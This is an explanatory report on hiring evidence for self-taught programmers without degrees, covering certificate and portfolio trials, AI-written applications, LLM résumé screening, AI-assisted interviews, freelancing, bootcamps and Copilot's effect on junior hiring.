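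This is good evidence of what job seekers do, but it doesn't show that employers reward them for it. The projects behind the increase used programming languages that pay well, and other developers bookmarked and copied them less often. If recruiters look only at totals, code that nobody uses may help a job seeker as much as code that people depend on. This signal may also lose value, since Ye (2025) found that AI coding tools reduce how much coding work reveals about less-established developers.

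### A trial of displaying online certificates

Randomised trials avoid the problem that contributors differ from non-contributors in other ways. *The Value of Non-Traditional Credentials in the Labor Market* (Athey and Palikot, 2024) reports a trial run with Coursera, an online course company. The trial's 880,000 participants had earned a certificate in computing, data science, information technology or business between September 2022 and March 2023. All of them lived in developing countries or had no college degree.

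Half of them, chosen at random, got a button that added the certificate to their LinkedIn profile in two clicks, and up to two messages encouraging them to add it. The other half could still add it by hand. The economists collected the LinkedIn profiles of about 37,000 of these people 8 to 12 months after they entered the trial.

About 17.3% of people who got no message reported a new job. The share was one percentage point higher among people who got a message, a relative increase of about 6%. The share reporting a new job in technology or management rose by 1.2 points from 12.7%. The gains were clearest among the third of people with the weakest job prospects, whose chance of a new job rose by 1.3 points from 11%, but it isn't statistically clear that their gain differed from that of the third with the best prospects.

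The messages raised the share of people displaying a certificate by only 2.8 percentage points. (The paper's abstract gives the rise as 17 percentage points, but its tables show that 17% is the increase relative to the starting level.) Athey and Palikot also estimated that, among people whom the messages persuaded to display a certificate, doing so raised the chance of a new job by 24 percentage points, with a range of uncertainty from about zero to 50 points.

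The estimate that one line on a profile more than doubles someone's chance of a new job is hard to believe. It assumes that the messages worked only by getting people to display the certificate. But one message opened by asking whether the reader was looking to boost their career, which may have prompted some people to start job hunting. The economists checked that the messages hadn't just led people to fill in their profiles more fully, and found a similar effect for jobs that began at least four months later. Neither check rules out extra job hunting. The one-point gain from the messages is solid, but the value of the certificate itself is much less certain.

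The result is weak evidence about American developers without degrees. About 85% of the people with LinkedIn data came from developing countries, and over half had a bachelor's degree or higher. The jobs included any whose title contained a word such as "software", "data" or "manager". Most of the certificates were for single short courses. An employer in a country where the applicant's university is unfamiliar may learn more from a Coursera certificate than a Californian company with 300 applicants would.

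### A trial of building a portfolio

The closest thing to a test of whether employers value projects comes from Poland, where Athey and Palikot (2022), in *Effective and Scalable Programs to Facilitate Labor Market Transitions for Women*, evaluated a programme called Challenges for women who had some technical skills but no technology job. Before designing it, they interviewed hiring managers at 12 Polish technology companies, who felt that female applicants lacked practical experience. The managers said a portfolio could change their minds but, like CodePath's respondents, doubted the value of generic online certificates.

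Participants did six assignments, one every two weeks, in either user experience design or React, a toolkit for building web pages. Practitioners designed the assignments to resemble real business tasks, and experts gave feedback. Each participant finished with a complete project to show employers. The programme cost about $15 a person.

More women applied than the programme could take, so the researchers chose randomly among 425 of them and followed their LinkedIn profiles for a year. The table shows the share of women outside the programme who had a technology job by then, and how many percentage points access to the programme added to that share.

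| Group | Without the programme | Added by the programme |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 27% | +11 |
| Under five years of work experience | 19% | +28 |
| Over five years of work experience | 31% | 0 |
| Degree in science, technology, engineering or maths | 28% | +12 |
| No such degree | 26% | +12 |

This is a large effect for a low-cost programme, and the estimate includes the roughly one-fifth of admitted women who never submitted an assignment. Allowing for the margin of error, the effect is between about 2 and 21 points for all applicants and between about 13 and 43 points for the less experienced women. The larger effect for less experienced women fits signalling theory, which predicts that a portfolio should help most when an employer has little other information about an applicant.

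But these results may not apply to someone who builds a portfolio alone. The programme combined practice, expert feedback, weekly talks and a portfolio, and Athey and Palikot acknowledge that they can't separate their effects. Women may gain more than men from proof of technical skill if employers underestimate them without it. About half of the participants were designers, not programmers, and a "technology job" included most roles at a technology company, even in marketing. The "No such degree" group mostly combines people with degrees in other subjects and people with no degree, so the last row doesn't show separately how non-graduates did.

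The timing was also favourable. The programme began in February 2022, when technology pay in Poland was growing by about 9% a year and AI tools could not yet build a React application on request. The trial shows that a good portfolio can get a beginner hired when employers need people, but it can't show how much a portfolio helps in a weak job market.

### Experiments with résumés

A more direct test would send real employers applications for junior programming jobs that were identical except that some listed projects, some an internship, and some better grades or a better school. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. The closest ones cover other skills or other jobs.

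In Germany, Piopiunik and colleagues varied the skills that CVs listed for a range of office jobs and found that basic IT skills made an interview invitation more likely. Rivas and colleagues asked people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to choose between invented workers. Participants preferred workers with online course credentials to workers with none, but this is a weak test, and the participants were not recruiters. The experiment on AI skills in software engineers' résumés used people with hiring experience, but its invented candidates had several years of paid work.

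So no good experiment supports the ranking of projects above degrees in CodePath's table. Internships are even harder to classify, because they are a form of work experience and many employers offer them only to enrolled students. A self-taught programmer may therefore have no way of getting one, although internships are the second most popular item in the table, excluding interviews.

### Five paid years, or projects only

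One self-taught developer without a degree may have worked as a programmer for five years, while another may have built several good projects but never had a programming job.

The first developer's main asset is their job history, and there is fairly strong direct evidence that employers value it. Employers recruited more people from other companies once GitHub made their paid work visible. Employment of older developers has held up much better than that of 22- to 25-year-olds, although age is only a rough guide to experience. Five years of experience meets the stated requirement in nearly all junior job advertisements and some senior ones.

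It is reasonable to infer that five years of experience makes up for a missing degree, but the evidence is indirect. The GitHub study found larger gains for people with less schooling, but its sample was well educated, so "less schooling" may often mean a bachelor's degree instead of a master's. No study covered here both compares developers with and without degrees who have the same paid experience and counts those who failed to get hired. Some recruiters will still filter out applicants without a degree before anyone reads about their experience.

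Personal projects probably add little for this developer. In Poland, the portfolio programme had no average benefit for women with over five years of work experience, but their experience was mostly in other fields, so this is weak evidence about an experienced programmer. A senior role in an open-source project is more promising, because it is associated with higher pay and a developer with five years' experience is much more likely than a beginner to earn one. The role itself probably raises pay by well under 18%.

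For the second developer, the only direct evidence that projects lead to jobs comes from the Polish trial, which covered women who had expert help and applied in a strong market. In the certificate trial, a nudge to display a certificate produced a gain of about one percentage point, mainly in developing countries. CodePath's respondents say they value projects, which is encouraging but is only evidence of their opinions.

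Projects built alone probably help people get a first programming job in the United States now, though probably less than the Polish programme did. Both points are inferences. Projects can only help if the application gets past the first filters and somebody looks at them, and a recruiter who opens the GitHub profile may look only at the totals. A project with real users or a maintainer who will vouch for the applicant should help more, because the recruiter can check that quickly, but nobody has tested this on beginners.

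Projects can also help at the interview, which CodePath's respondents ranked above everything else. An applicant who has kept a program running for two years can explain why it broke and what they changed. For someone with no job history, that may be the most valuable use of a project, but they have to get the interview first.

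## Can applicants still prove their skill when AI can do the work?

AI tools can now build the kind of project that used to show a beginner could program. In the first section's invented example, a good portfolio raised the chance that an applicant was able from 30% to 56%, because 60% of able applicants had one, compared with 20% of the rest. Suppose AI lets 90% of able applicants and 80% of the others present a good portfolio. Then

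$$P(\text{able}\mid\text{good portfolio}) = \frac{0.9\times 0.3}{0.9\times 0.3+0.8\times 0.7} = \frac{0.27}{0.83}\approx 0.33$$

A good portfolio now raises the chance that an applicant is skilled only from 30% to 33%. Requiring one also barely shortens the employer's list, because 83 of every 100 applicants have one, up from 32.

Of the 17 applicants without a good portfolio, three (18%) are able, the same share as among the 68 without one in the original example. Lacking a good portfolio therefore counts against an applicant as much as before, but having one hardly helps.

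AI also leaves employers less sure of an applicant after later checks. In the original example, passing a coding test that able people passed three times as often as others raised the chance that an applicant was able to 79%. After the weakened portfolio, passing the same test raises it to 59%. If applicants take the test at home and AI narrows the gap in pass rates as much as it did for portfolios, the figure is 35%. Passing a supervised test with no portfolio gives 56%, so nearly all the useful evidence would come from the test.

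Nobody seems to have measured how much AI has weakened programmers' portfolios as evidence of skill. The closest measurements are of cover letters, which AI could imitate earlier.

### Cover letters before and after ChatGPT

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off tasks and freelancers reply with a price and a short written proposal. Their data cover 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 jobs, which were posted from January 2021 to July 2024 and had budgets between $30 and $250.

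The economists used a language model to score how well each proposal fitted the job, from 0 to 18. The model answered nine questions, such as whether the writer had read the details and understood the goal. Five were about tailoring and counted double. A proposal copied almost word for word from another by the same worker got nothing for those five. The economists focused on tailoring because, before AI, it took a freelancer time on every application.

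That time averaged only about a minute and a half, but freelancers who spent longer wrote better-tailored proposals and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. This pattern is close to Spence's account of a signal.

Before ChatGPT, improving a proposal by one standard deviation raised a freelancer's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. For jobs posted after late March 2024, it helped as much as a $15 cut. Over the same period, the value of a better reputation score, which depends mostly on past work on the site, rose from $28 to $46.

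In April 2023, a freelancing site added a button that writes proposals. Proposals from this tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. Among the tool's proposals, the ones freelancers spent longest on scored lowest. The score no longer predicted whether the person hired would do the job well.

To estimate who loses, Galdin and Silbert modelled the market using data from before ChatGPT, then simulated it without written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able freelancers tend to charge more, so when employers can't judge ability, less able people who charge less win more of the work. Average pay fell by 5%.

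The 19% and 14% figures describe an extreme case in which proposals have no influence, whereas real proposals kept some after ChatGPT. The figures also depend on a model that infers freelancers' ability from their asking prices and the time they spent. The observed average winning price fell by about 5%, from $113 to $108, but the average asking price fell by nearly as much. The evidence that proposals lost much of their value is therefore stronger than the evidence about which freelancers lost out.

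*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) uses data from the same site, so it is only partly independent. It covers more than 100,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing over eight months of 2023. After the site launched its writing tool, the correlation between tailoring and being contacted by the employer fell by 52%, while the correlation between reputation and being contacted rose by 22%. Employers who had recently hired on the site reacted more strongly than others.

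The first correlation also fell for letters that freelancers wrote without the tool. Employers couldn't tell which letters were written with it, so people who still wrote their own lost the benefit as well.

Cui, Dias and Ye found no change in overall hiring, pay or job completion, but their data end five months after the launch, so they may have missed slower effects. Even if total hiring stays the same, a shift towards reputation favours established freelancers. The weight on reputation grew just as the share of applications from people who had never won a job on the site rose from 13% before ChatGPT to 21% afterwards. Reputation may also be a poor guide to ability. Galdin and Silbert estimate that what employers can observe about freelancers, including their reputation, explains only about 3% of the differences in ability.

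### Why writing help can also improve hiring

An earlier experiment found that writing help got more people hired without disappointing employers. Van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, studied 480,948 people who joined an online job site in June and July 2021. (Later papers cite it as Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton.) A randomly chosen half got software that underlined mistakes in their profiles and suggested corrections.

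Among people whose profiles the site approved, about 3.1% of those without the software found work in their first month. The software raised that share by a quarter of a percentage point, a relative gain of 8% (margin of error 3% to 13%). Employers privately rated hires from both groups at about 8.8 out of 10.

The ratings suggest that better writing made it easier for employers to see what an applicant could do, which the economists call the "clarity view". If clean writing were instead a sign of ability, the software would have disguised weaker workers and employers should have been less happy with them, but they weren't.

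The two findings are compatible because the tools did different things. The 2021 software corrected sentences that the applicant had already written, and it couldn't invent experience or reply to a particular job. Freelancer.com's tool wrote replies that seemed to come from someone who had read the job description and thought about it, and employers had been using such replies as evidence. The 2021 experiment also covered too little of the market to change what employers believed about well-written profiles, whereas by 2023 any freelancer could use AI. Some of the 8% gain may have come from displacing other applicants, which the experiment couldn't measure.

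Using AI to write a clearer explanation of a project makes a self-taught developer's skill easier to judge, but having AI write the whole program gives an employer little to judge.

The overall damage may also be smaller than the portfolio example implies. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a paper on AI and the training of elite performers, cites experiments by Cowgill and colleagues on hiring and start-up investing, in which evaluators' accuracy fell by 4% to 9% when applicants could use ChatGPT.

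### Thousands of applications and automatic filters

AI also makes applying faster. The average coding job on Freelancer.com attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, but employers seriously considered only about 12 before and 17 after. Conventional employers can receive far more applications. For *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) advertised one post for a junior front-end engineer, who builds the parts of a website that users see, and received 34,493 applications. A recruiter spending a minute on each would need more than 14 working weeks.

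Many employers use software to rank or reject applicants, and some of it now relies on language models, which tend to favour their own writing. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several language models produce their own versions of 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common, then asked each model to choose between versions. The major models favoured their own text over human writing even after the researchers controlled for quality, with a measured bias of 67% to 82%.

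In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their résumés with the same AI model the employer used were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own. The gap was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting. Telling the model to ignore where a résumé came from, or combining its results with those of smaller models, reduced the bias toward its own writing by 17% to 63%. The simulations used models from 2024 and early 2025, and applicants seldom know which model an employer uses. The bias doesn't depend on education, since a self-taught applicant can rewrite a résumé with AI as easily as a graduate can.

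A more basic problem is the accuracy of AI résumé screening. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, 2026) found that many models could not consistently pick the résumé of the better-qualified candidate. When two candidates were equally qualified, the models often picked one when they should have declined to choose.

### Do the filters favour degrees and job titles?

The most detailed evidence about developers comes from *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026), a study from France by researchers at Malt, an online marketplace for freelancers. They created 10,800 profiles of full-stack developers, who work on both the visible part of a website and the systems behind it. They matched each profile with 16 projects that asked for at least five years of experience, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model Malt uses, score every match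 out of 10. The table shows how many points a profile lost, on average, by differing from the ideal one in a single respect.

| Difference from the ideal profile | Points lost |
|---|---|
| One year of experience | 2.25 |
| No past jobs or ratings on the marketplace | 1.2 |
| Very different technologies from those requested | 0.7 |
| Wants to work remotely when the project is on site | 0.5 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | 0.06 |

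The penalty for too little experience was more than 35 times the penalty for the lower degree. A developer with one year of experience and the right technologies would score about 1.5 points below someone with five years and the wrong ones. That is probably reasonable for a post that needs five years, but applying the same scoring to junior posts would undervalue beginners who had taught themselves the right skills. Working for a large company instead of a small one added only 0.04 points, so the filter gave far more weight to years of experience than to employer size.

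Every profile listed a degree, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to an applicant without one. It also covers one model and only freelancers, whose clients may care less about education than employers do.

Two other studies tested whether a candidate's institution affects the scores that language models give. For *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025), Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues changed the names, genders and colleges on résumés for 40 occupations and had 12 models score them. Bias by college was more common than bias by gender or race, although OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the newest models in the study, showed almost none. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that four models gave higher scores to candidates from prestigious institutions. Publishing in a top journal affected the score nearly six times as much as the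 institution did, which suggests that a recognised achievement can outweigh a less prestigious university. Few junior developers have a comparable achievement, though an accepted contribution to a well-known open-source project may come close.

There is fairly good evidence that AI filters work against people without much paid experience, but none on whether they work against people without degrees. An employer can also set the software to reject anyone without a degree, however the model would have rated them.

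### Interviewing every applicant with AI

An AI system can also test applicants before anyone reads their résumés. Aka and colleagues ran two experiments with an AI interviewer from the recruitment company micro1. In 30 to 40 minutes, the interviewer asks about each skill the job needs, follows up on the answers and sets a short coding task. Recruiters then get a report that rates each skill.

In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed the AI interview. The researchers randomly assigned each applicant to recruiters who saw only the résumé and an automatic score for it, or to recruiters who also saw the interview report. A hiring manager then interviewed the shortlisted candidates without knowing which group they came from. Of those chosen with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those chosen without it. The margin of error for this gap runs from about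 1 to 34 points, so the report probably helped, but how much is very uncertain.

Recruiters who had the report chose people with weaker résumé scores and stronger interviews. This suggests that recruiters will look past a résumé when they have better evidence, which is encouraging for self-taught applicants. In the second experiment, with 34,493 applications, about a fifth of people who completed the interview had listed a required skill that the AI found no sign of. An independent expert who checked a sample of recordings agreed with 96% of the AI's judgements on whether people had a skill.

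The interviews improved predictions most for juniors. Aka and colleagues used past data to test how well they could predict who would pass the final interview. They measured the chance that their prediction would rank a successful candidate above an unsuccessful one, where 50% is a coin toss. Including the earlier interview raised this chance from 62% to 79% for juniors, and from 78% to 86% for more senior candidates, whose résumés already gave more information.

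Two of the researchers work at micro1, which sells the system. The experiments also measured success by a second interview, so they can't show whether the people chosen were good at the job.

### What has changed in technical interviews

In a remote coding interview, a candidate can now have an AI tool produce the code and an explanation of it while the interviewer watches. *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (2026) argues that a correct answer in a remote interview may therefore no longer show whose reasoning produced it, but it warns against concluding that remote interviews are useless. It also cites a survey of 32 people who recruit software engineers, most of them at organisations that had not changed their methods in response to AI.

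*Four Years of GenAI* (2026), a survey of teachers and hiring professionals, found that 58% of the hiring professionals often or always asked candidates about their AI use. Only 27% were confident that their methods could identify genuine skill. Many had moved towards live tasks where they could watch candidates work, and some asked candidates to explain what they had done, which is hard to fake.

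The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, reported on a survey of 63 interviewers who described harder questions, growing worries about cheating and more interview rounds that allow AI. Interviewing candidates in person makes hidden help much harder to use, but none of these surveys measures how many employers have returned to in-person interviews. These interviews also require travel and staff time, so employers are likely to save them for the last few candidates.

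Canva, which makes design software, has taken the opposite approach. According to Newton's *Yes, You Can Use AI in Our Interviews. In fact, we insist*, the company now expects candidates for several engineering roles to use AI tools in interviews. Canva found that AI could solve its old questions in seconds, and that some candidates were secretly using tools built to avoid detection. So it replaced a round on algorithms and data structures with a longer and vaguer problem, such as building a control system for take-offs and landings at a busy airport.

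*AI Interview Success*, by another Canva engineer (Hörnlund, 2025), describes what interviewers look for. Strong candidates ask what the system needs to do before they start, use AI for routine parts, check its output and explain every decision at the end. Weak candidates accept whatever the AI writes or show off their prompts. Hörnlund advises candidates to answer the interviewer's questions with their own thoughts before consulting the AI.

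Meta's change is less well documented in public. 404 Media's *Meta Is Going to Let Job Candidates Use AI During Coding Tests* reported internal messages about the plan. Wahome, a former Meta engineer, writes in the guide *Using AI in Meta's AI-assisted coding interview (with real prompts and examples)* that the pilot began in October 2025. Hello Interview, an interview-preparation company, quotes a Meta explanation that the new round resembles the job more closely and "makes LLM-based cheating less effective". Hello Interview's accounts come from candidates for senior and management posts, so they offer little evidence of how beginners cope.

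Northeastern University's *Google’s AI-Assisted Coding Interview (2026 Guide)* (2026) describes an internal plan for a pilot that lets candidates for junior and mid-level roles on some American teams use an AI assistant in interviews. A Google spokesperson confirmed that the assistant would be Google's Gemini. The pilot was still running in November 2026, according to *A proposal* (2026), an essay on interviewing junior engineers.

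Some employers still give take-home assignments but follow them with live questions. Datadog, which monitors software for other businesses, tells candidates to expect questions about anything they submit. It also allows AI in some interviews and tells candidates in advance.

These changes could help or hurt self-taught applicants. Algorithms and data structures are standard parts of a computer science degree, so dropping a round on them removes one of graduates' advantages. But the new rounds favor people who can turn a vague request into a working system and notice when generated code is unsafe, and paid work is a good place to learn both. Newton also found that candidates with little experience of AI tools often struggled, but that inexperience is easier to fix at home than a lack of paid work.

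### Do the new interviews predict job performance?

Newton writes that Canva's AI-assisted interviews provide "strong predictive signals" about candidates but gives no figures. Testing this would mean comparing interview scores with job performance a year or two later. Canva changed its interviews only in 2025, so there has been little time to do this. Even then, the company would have no performance data on the applicants it rejected.

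The best general evidence is about how interviews are run. *A proposal* cites 2022 research by Sackett and colleagues on the correlation between interview scores and later job performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions, and 0.19 for free-flowing conversations. Interview scores therefore account for about 18% of the differences in performance between people when interviews are structured, and about 4% when they are not. The research doesn't cover coding interviews with AI assistants, but it suggests that giving every candidate the same problem and marking scheme could matter more than whether they may use AI.

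An employer that replaces its coding test with an informal chat could get worse information about applicants' skills. Conversation may also favour people who share the interviewer's background, which could be a particular problem for applicants who didn't go to university.

### Tests of skill or a return to records?

Suppose that 40% of graduate applicants are able, compared with 30% of those without a degree. Before AI, a self-taught applicant with a good portfolio would have had a 56% chance of being able, higher than the average graduate's 40%. With AI-built portfolios, that chance falls to 33%, so an employer that knows nothing else should prefer the graduate.

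A supervised test can reverse this. A self-taught applicant who passes has a 56% chance of being capable, again higher than for a graduate who hasn't taken the test. But a graduate who passes has a 67% chance. A company with one post and several graduates who pass would still hire one of them, so tests help self-taught applicants most when an employer has more posts than graduates who pass.

*Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect employers to rely more on records. In its model, an employer can see credentials and work history but has to infer other qualities from material that applicants can embellish, some more easily than others. As these differences between applicants grow, the employer finds it harder to tell a good applicant from one who is merely good at embellishing, and the best policy moves closer to choosing on credentials and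 work history alone.

Qian and Yu's result depends on the assumption that, among people with the same credentials and history, skill at embellishing is unrelated to skill at the job. Their example is surgeons, whose ability to polish a résumé with AI doesn't indicate how well they operate. The assumption fits programming badly, because a developer who gets good code out of an AI agent is using a skill the job now requires. The theory therefore applies better to cover letters and résumés than to a live coding round that allows AI.

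One proposed compromise is for the employer to accept applicants with strong records without asking for extra material, and to offer some of the others an optional, demanding route based on work they submit. In the model, this captures nearly all the benefit that submitted work can still provide. But as applicants' ability to fake work becomes more uneven, the second route fills a smaller share of posts, so it would give self-taught developers only a limited way in.

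Qian and Yu describe a related model by Ashlagi and colleagues in which employers rely more on experience as applications become less informative, and so reject beginners who would have done the job well. A fairly cheap test between the résumé and the full interview can give those beginners another chance. The AI interviews in Aka and colleagues' experiments are a real example.

So far there is more evidence that employers are relying on applicants' records again than that cheap tests are becoming common. Employers on Freelancer.com put more weight on reputation within months of the new writing tool's introduction. *A proposal* also cites a finding by The Pragmatic Engineer that a growing share of new software engineering graduates come from elite universities. In SignalFire's data, fewer graduates of top programmes are getting jobs at the largest technology companies, but both findings could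 be true if hiring from other universities has fallen even further. Personal recommendations should also gain value, because a colleague who vouches for an applicant risks their own reputation.

A self-taught developer with five years of paid work probably gains from this shift, because AI has weakened job history less than other kinds of evidence. A self-taught beginner probably loses, unless the employer tests people before filtering them by experience. Most of the new interview formats come after that filter, so a beginner with no paid work may never get to try Canva's airport problem, even if they would be very good at it.

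Testing everyone first takes more of applicants' time. About 75% of the people whom Aka and colleagues invited to an AI interview never completed it. Résumé quality, education and experience explained less than 1% of the variation in who finished, so the interview wasn't mainly driving away people with weak records. But in a separate experiment they cite, by Avery and colleagues, an AI-assessed interview put off the most qualified applicants and women in particular. An applicant who did a 35-minute interview for each of 200 jobs would spend about 117 hours on them, nearly three working weeks. That may still be worthwhile for a beginner whom a résumé filter would have rejected anyway, because each dropout means one fewer competitor.

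## How do beginners without a degree get their first paid experience?

People without degrees have found their first paid programming work on freelancing sites, through bootcamps and apprenticeships, at small businesses, and inside companies that already employed them in another role. By 2026 several of these routes were narrower than in 2021. The evidence is much better for freelancing sites and large companies than for the others.

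### Coding jobs on freelancing sites

Anyone can bid for a task on a freelancing site, with or without a degree, and each finished task earns a public rating that makes the next one easier to win.

The best-known study of these sites after ChatGPT's release barely covers programming. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed freelancers on Upwork, one of the largest sites. In a Brookings summary, *Is generative AI a job killer?*, they report that freelancers offering proofreading and other text work won about 2% fewer contracts a month and earned about 5% less, relative to freelancers in less exposed work. Those with the best track records lost most, perhaps because weaker rivals could now produce similar work with AI. The same change in coding would help beginners, but the evidence there is less encouraging.

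Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, analysed 1.2 million posts on one large site from July 2021 to July 2023. They compared coding, writing and engineering jobs with data entry, audio and video jobs, which they expected ChatGPT to affect less. Within eight months of its release, posts for software, app and web development had fallen by 21% relative to the comparison group. Their averages suggest that weekly software posts in a typical country fell by about 30%, while posts in the comparison group fell by about 12%:

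$$1-\frac{0.70}{0.88}\approx 0.20$$

So freelance programmers saw a drop of more than 21%, and part of it had nothing to do with ChatGPT. The 21% could also underestimate AI's effect, because AI can do some data entry too.

According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), Qiao and colleagues found that web developers completed more tasks and earned more after ChatGPT came out. Both results could be true if small jobs disappeared and the remaining developers did bigger ones. The review also notes that the remaining posts in exposed categories tended to be more complex and better paid. Losing small jobs would be bad for beginners, who usually start with them. In *Winners and losers of generative AI*, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues found that demand for machine learning programming grew by 24% and demand for chatbot development nearly tripled. But demand for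 novices generally fell, even in the fields that AI complements.

The newest figures come from OpenAI and Upwork, which both benefit if clients keep using AI and hiring freelancers. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) reports that web development's share of Upwork posts fell by 1.98 percentage points between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, while the share for scripts and small utilities fell by 0.35. Mobile development gained 2.27 points and software testing 0.58. These shares don't show whether the total amount of programming work grew, but they suggest that a beginner who has learned only to build websites is competing for a shrinking part of it. Posts that involve AI offered budgets about 52% higher than similar posts that didn't, but they also combined more varied tasks, which a first-time freelancer may struggle to deliver.

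Competition has also grown. Demirci and colleagues found that clients awarded only about a quarter of the jobs they posted. In Galdin and Silbert's data on cover letters, the average coding job drew 63 applications after ChatGPT, up from 29. If both figures apply to the same site, about one application in 250 wins a job, compared with one in 116 before. Freelancers used to spend a minute and a half on a proposal. At that rate, 250 applications take more than six hours, for a job that pays about $108. A beginner with no ratings probably faces worse odds.

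### What a first job and a review are worth

In an experiment reported in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, the economist Amanda Pallais (2014) hired 952 randomly selected workers on an online marketplace and gave each a public review, some detailed and some brief. These workers did substantially better afterwards than similar people she hadn't hired, and detailed reviews helped more than brief ones. Because she chose them at random, the gain came from the job and the review rather than from greater ability.

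Pallais argues that clients hire too few beginners because a review benefits the worker and later clients, but not the client who took the risk. Suppose a client pays $100 for a task, and using a beginner adds $150 in checking and corrections. The review then raises the beginner's earnings by $400 over the next year, so the hire is worthwhile overall. But even a beginner who worked for free would save the client only $100, which doesn't cover the extra $150, so the client hires someone with ratings.

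AI has probably made a beginner's first client review both more valuable and harder to get, since clients on Freelancer.com now put more weight on reputation than on proposals. Freelancing may also teach a beginner less than a job on a team, where they could ask a senior colleague for help. According to *From Producing to Validating* (2026), freelancers use AI to organise their learning but don't trust it as their main teacher, because it is inconsistent and they have to check what it produces.

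### Bootcamps

Bootcamps teach programming in a few months and attract students largely with the promise of a job. Students have reason to be wary of placement rates that nobody outside the company has checked. In April 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, found that BloomTech, formerly Lambda School, had advertised placement rates of 71% to 86%. The company's internal figures were closer to 50%, and as low as 30% for some groups of students.

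Reuters reported in August 2025 that 37% of students on the bootcamp Codesmith's part-time course in 2023 had found a full-time technical job within six months of graduating, down from 83% in the second half of 2021. Codesmith publishes its results using a standard shared with other bootcamps. Many bootcamp students already have a degree, so the rate for those without one may be lower still. Most of the drop came before coding agents, so the end of the hiring boom is more likely than AI to be the main cause.

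Some bootcamp providers have left the business. 2U, which ran bootcamps under many universities' names, announced in December 2024 that it would stop offering them. A bootcamp can still teach someone to program, but the engineering leaders in CodePath's survey gave credential programmes little weight.

### Apprenticeships, internships and internal moves

Apprentices earn a wage while they learn, which suits people who can't afford to study full-time. IBM has said that about 90% of its apprentices went on to permanent jobs at the company, but few employers run similar programs. The Department of Labor has put the completion rate for American registered apprenticeships in all occupations below 35%. Neither figure is a good guide to a typical software apprentice's chances, because IBM chooses its apprentices carefully and most registered apprenticeships are outside software.

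The best evidence on large companies groups interns, trainees and other early-career staff together. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) studied 5,414 multinational companies that already used GitHub's business product to manage their code. These companies review their GitHub contracts on schedules set before GitHub Copilot's business version came out in January 2023. Buying Copilot was easier during a review, so some companies had a reason to buy it earlier that was unrelated to their hiring plans.

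A year after a review, companies were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than companies still waiting for a review, and they hired 7.6% fewer technical staff a month. If the whole difference in hiring came from the fifth of companies that adopted Copilot because of the review, those companies must have cut hiring by far more than 7.6%. The economists' quarterly estimate for them is a 29% cut, with a margin of error from a 61% fall to a 9% rise.

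Companies that adopted Copilot because of a review hired about 40% fewer junior software engineers, while hiring of experienced ones showed no clear change. The fall was concentrated among juniors who mostly write code. This is stronger evidence that AI reduces junior hiring than comparisons between occupations, but it covers only large companies and ends in June 2025. Dillon works at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, the maker of Copilot. The economists estimate that Copilot accounts for 10% to 51% of the fall in these companies' technical hiring from 2022 to 2024, depending on whether every adopter reacted as strongly as those that adopted it because of a review.

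Someone already working at a company in another role, such as customer support, has an advantage over outsiders because managers have seen them work. But in Raymond and Dillon's data, internal hires into junior software engineering fell by about 10% after a review, and external hires by about 9%. The internal estimate is uncertain enough to be consistent with no change. Internal hires include anyone who had worked at the company in the previous year, even as an intern, so a past internship gave no clear protection either. For experienced roles, external hiring fell by 13% while internal hiring held up, so knowing the company seems to help most once someone is already an engineer.

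Junior jobs that involve less coding may be a better route. The estimates for junior hiring in infrastructure, cybersecurity, systems and design engineering were all positive, though each was uncertain on its own. Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical hires went into the roles that involve the most coding, and the economists estimate that adoption cuts this to 52%. Design engineering here mostly means hardware, which usually needs an engineering degree. The other three are more plausible for a self-taught programmer, who could do some paid programming there and move to a job with more coding later. The data don't show how many of these hires had degrees.

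### Small businesses

Smaller businesses are another possible way in, and the Associated Press reports that they increasingly hire computing graduates. *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026) describes Jack Zemke, a Tulane University student who had sent out hundreds of applications with little response. At an engineering conference, he talked about a group project to build an AI search tool. An employee of a civil engineering firm told him that the firm needed someone to promote AI internally. He worked there for a year and then joined an AI startup.

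Zemke got the job because he had built something relevant and met someone who could see its use, and a self-taught person without a degree could do both. His year at the engineering firm also gave him paid experience that a startup recognised. Small companies may have fewer formal filters too. Samir Khuller, who chairs computer science at Northwestern University, told the reporters that many of the small companies now hiring lack large human resources departments.

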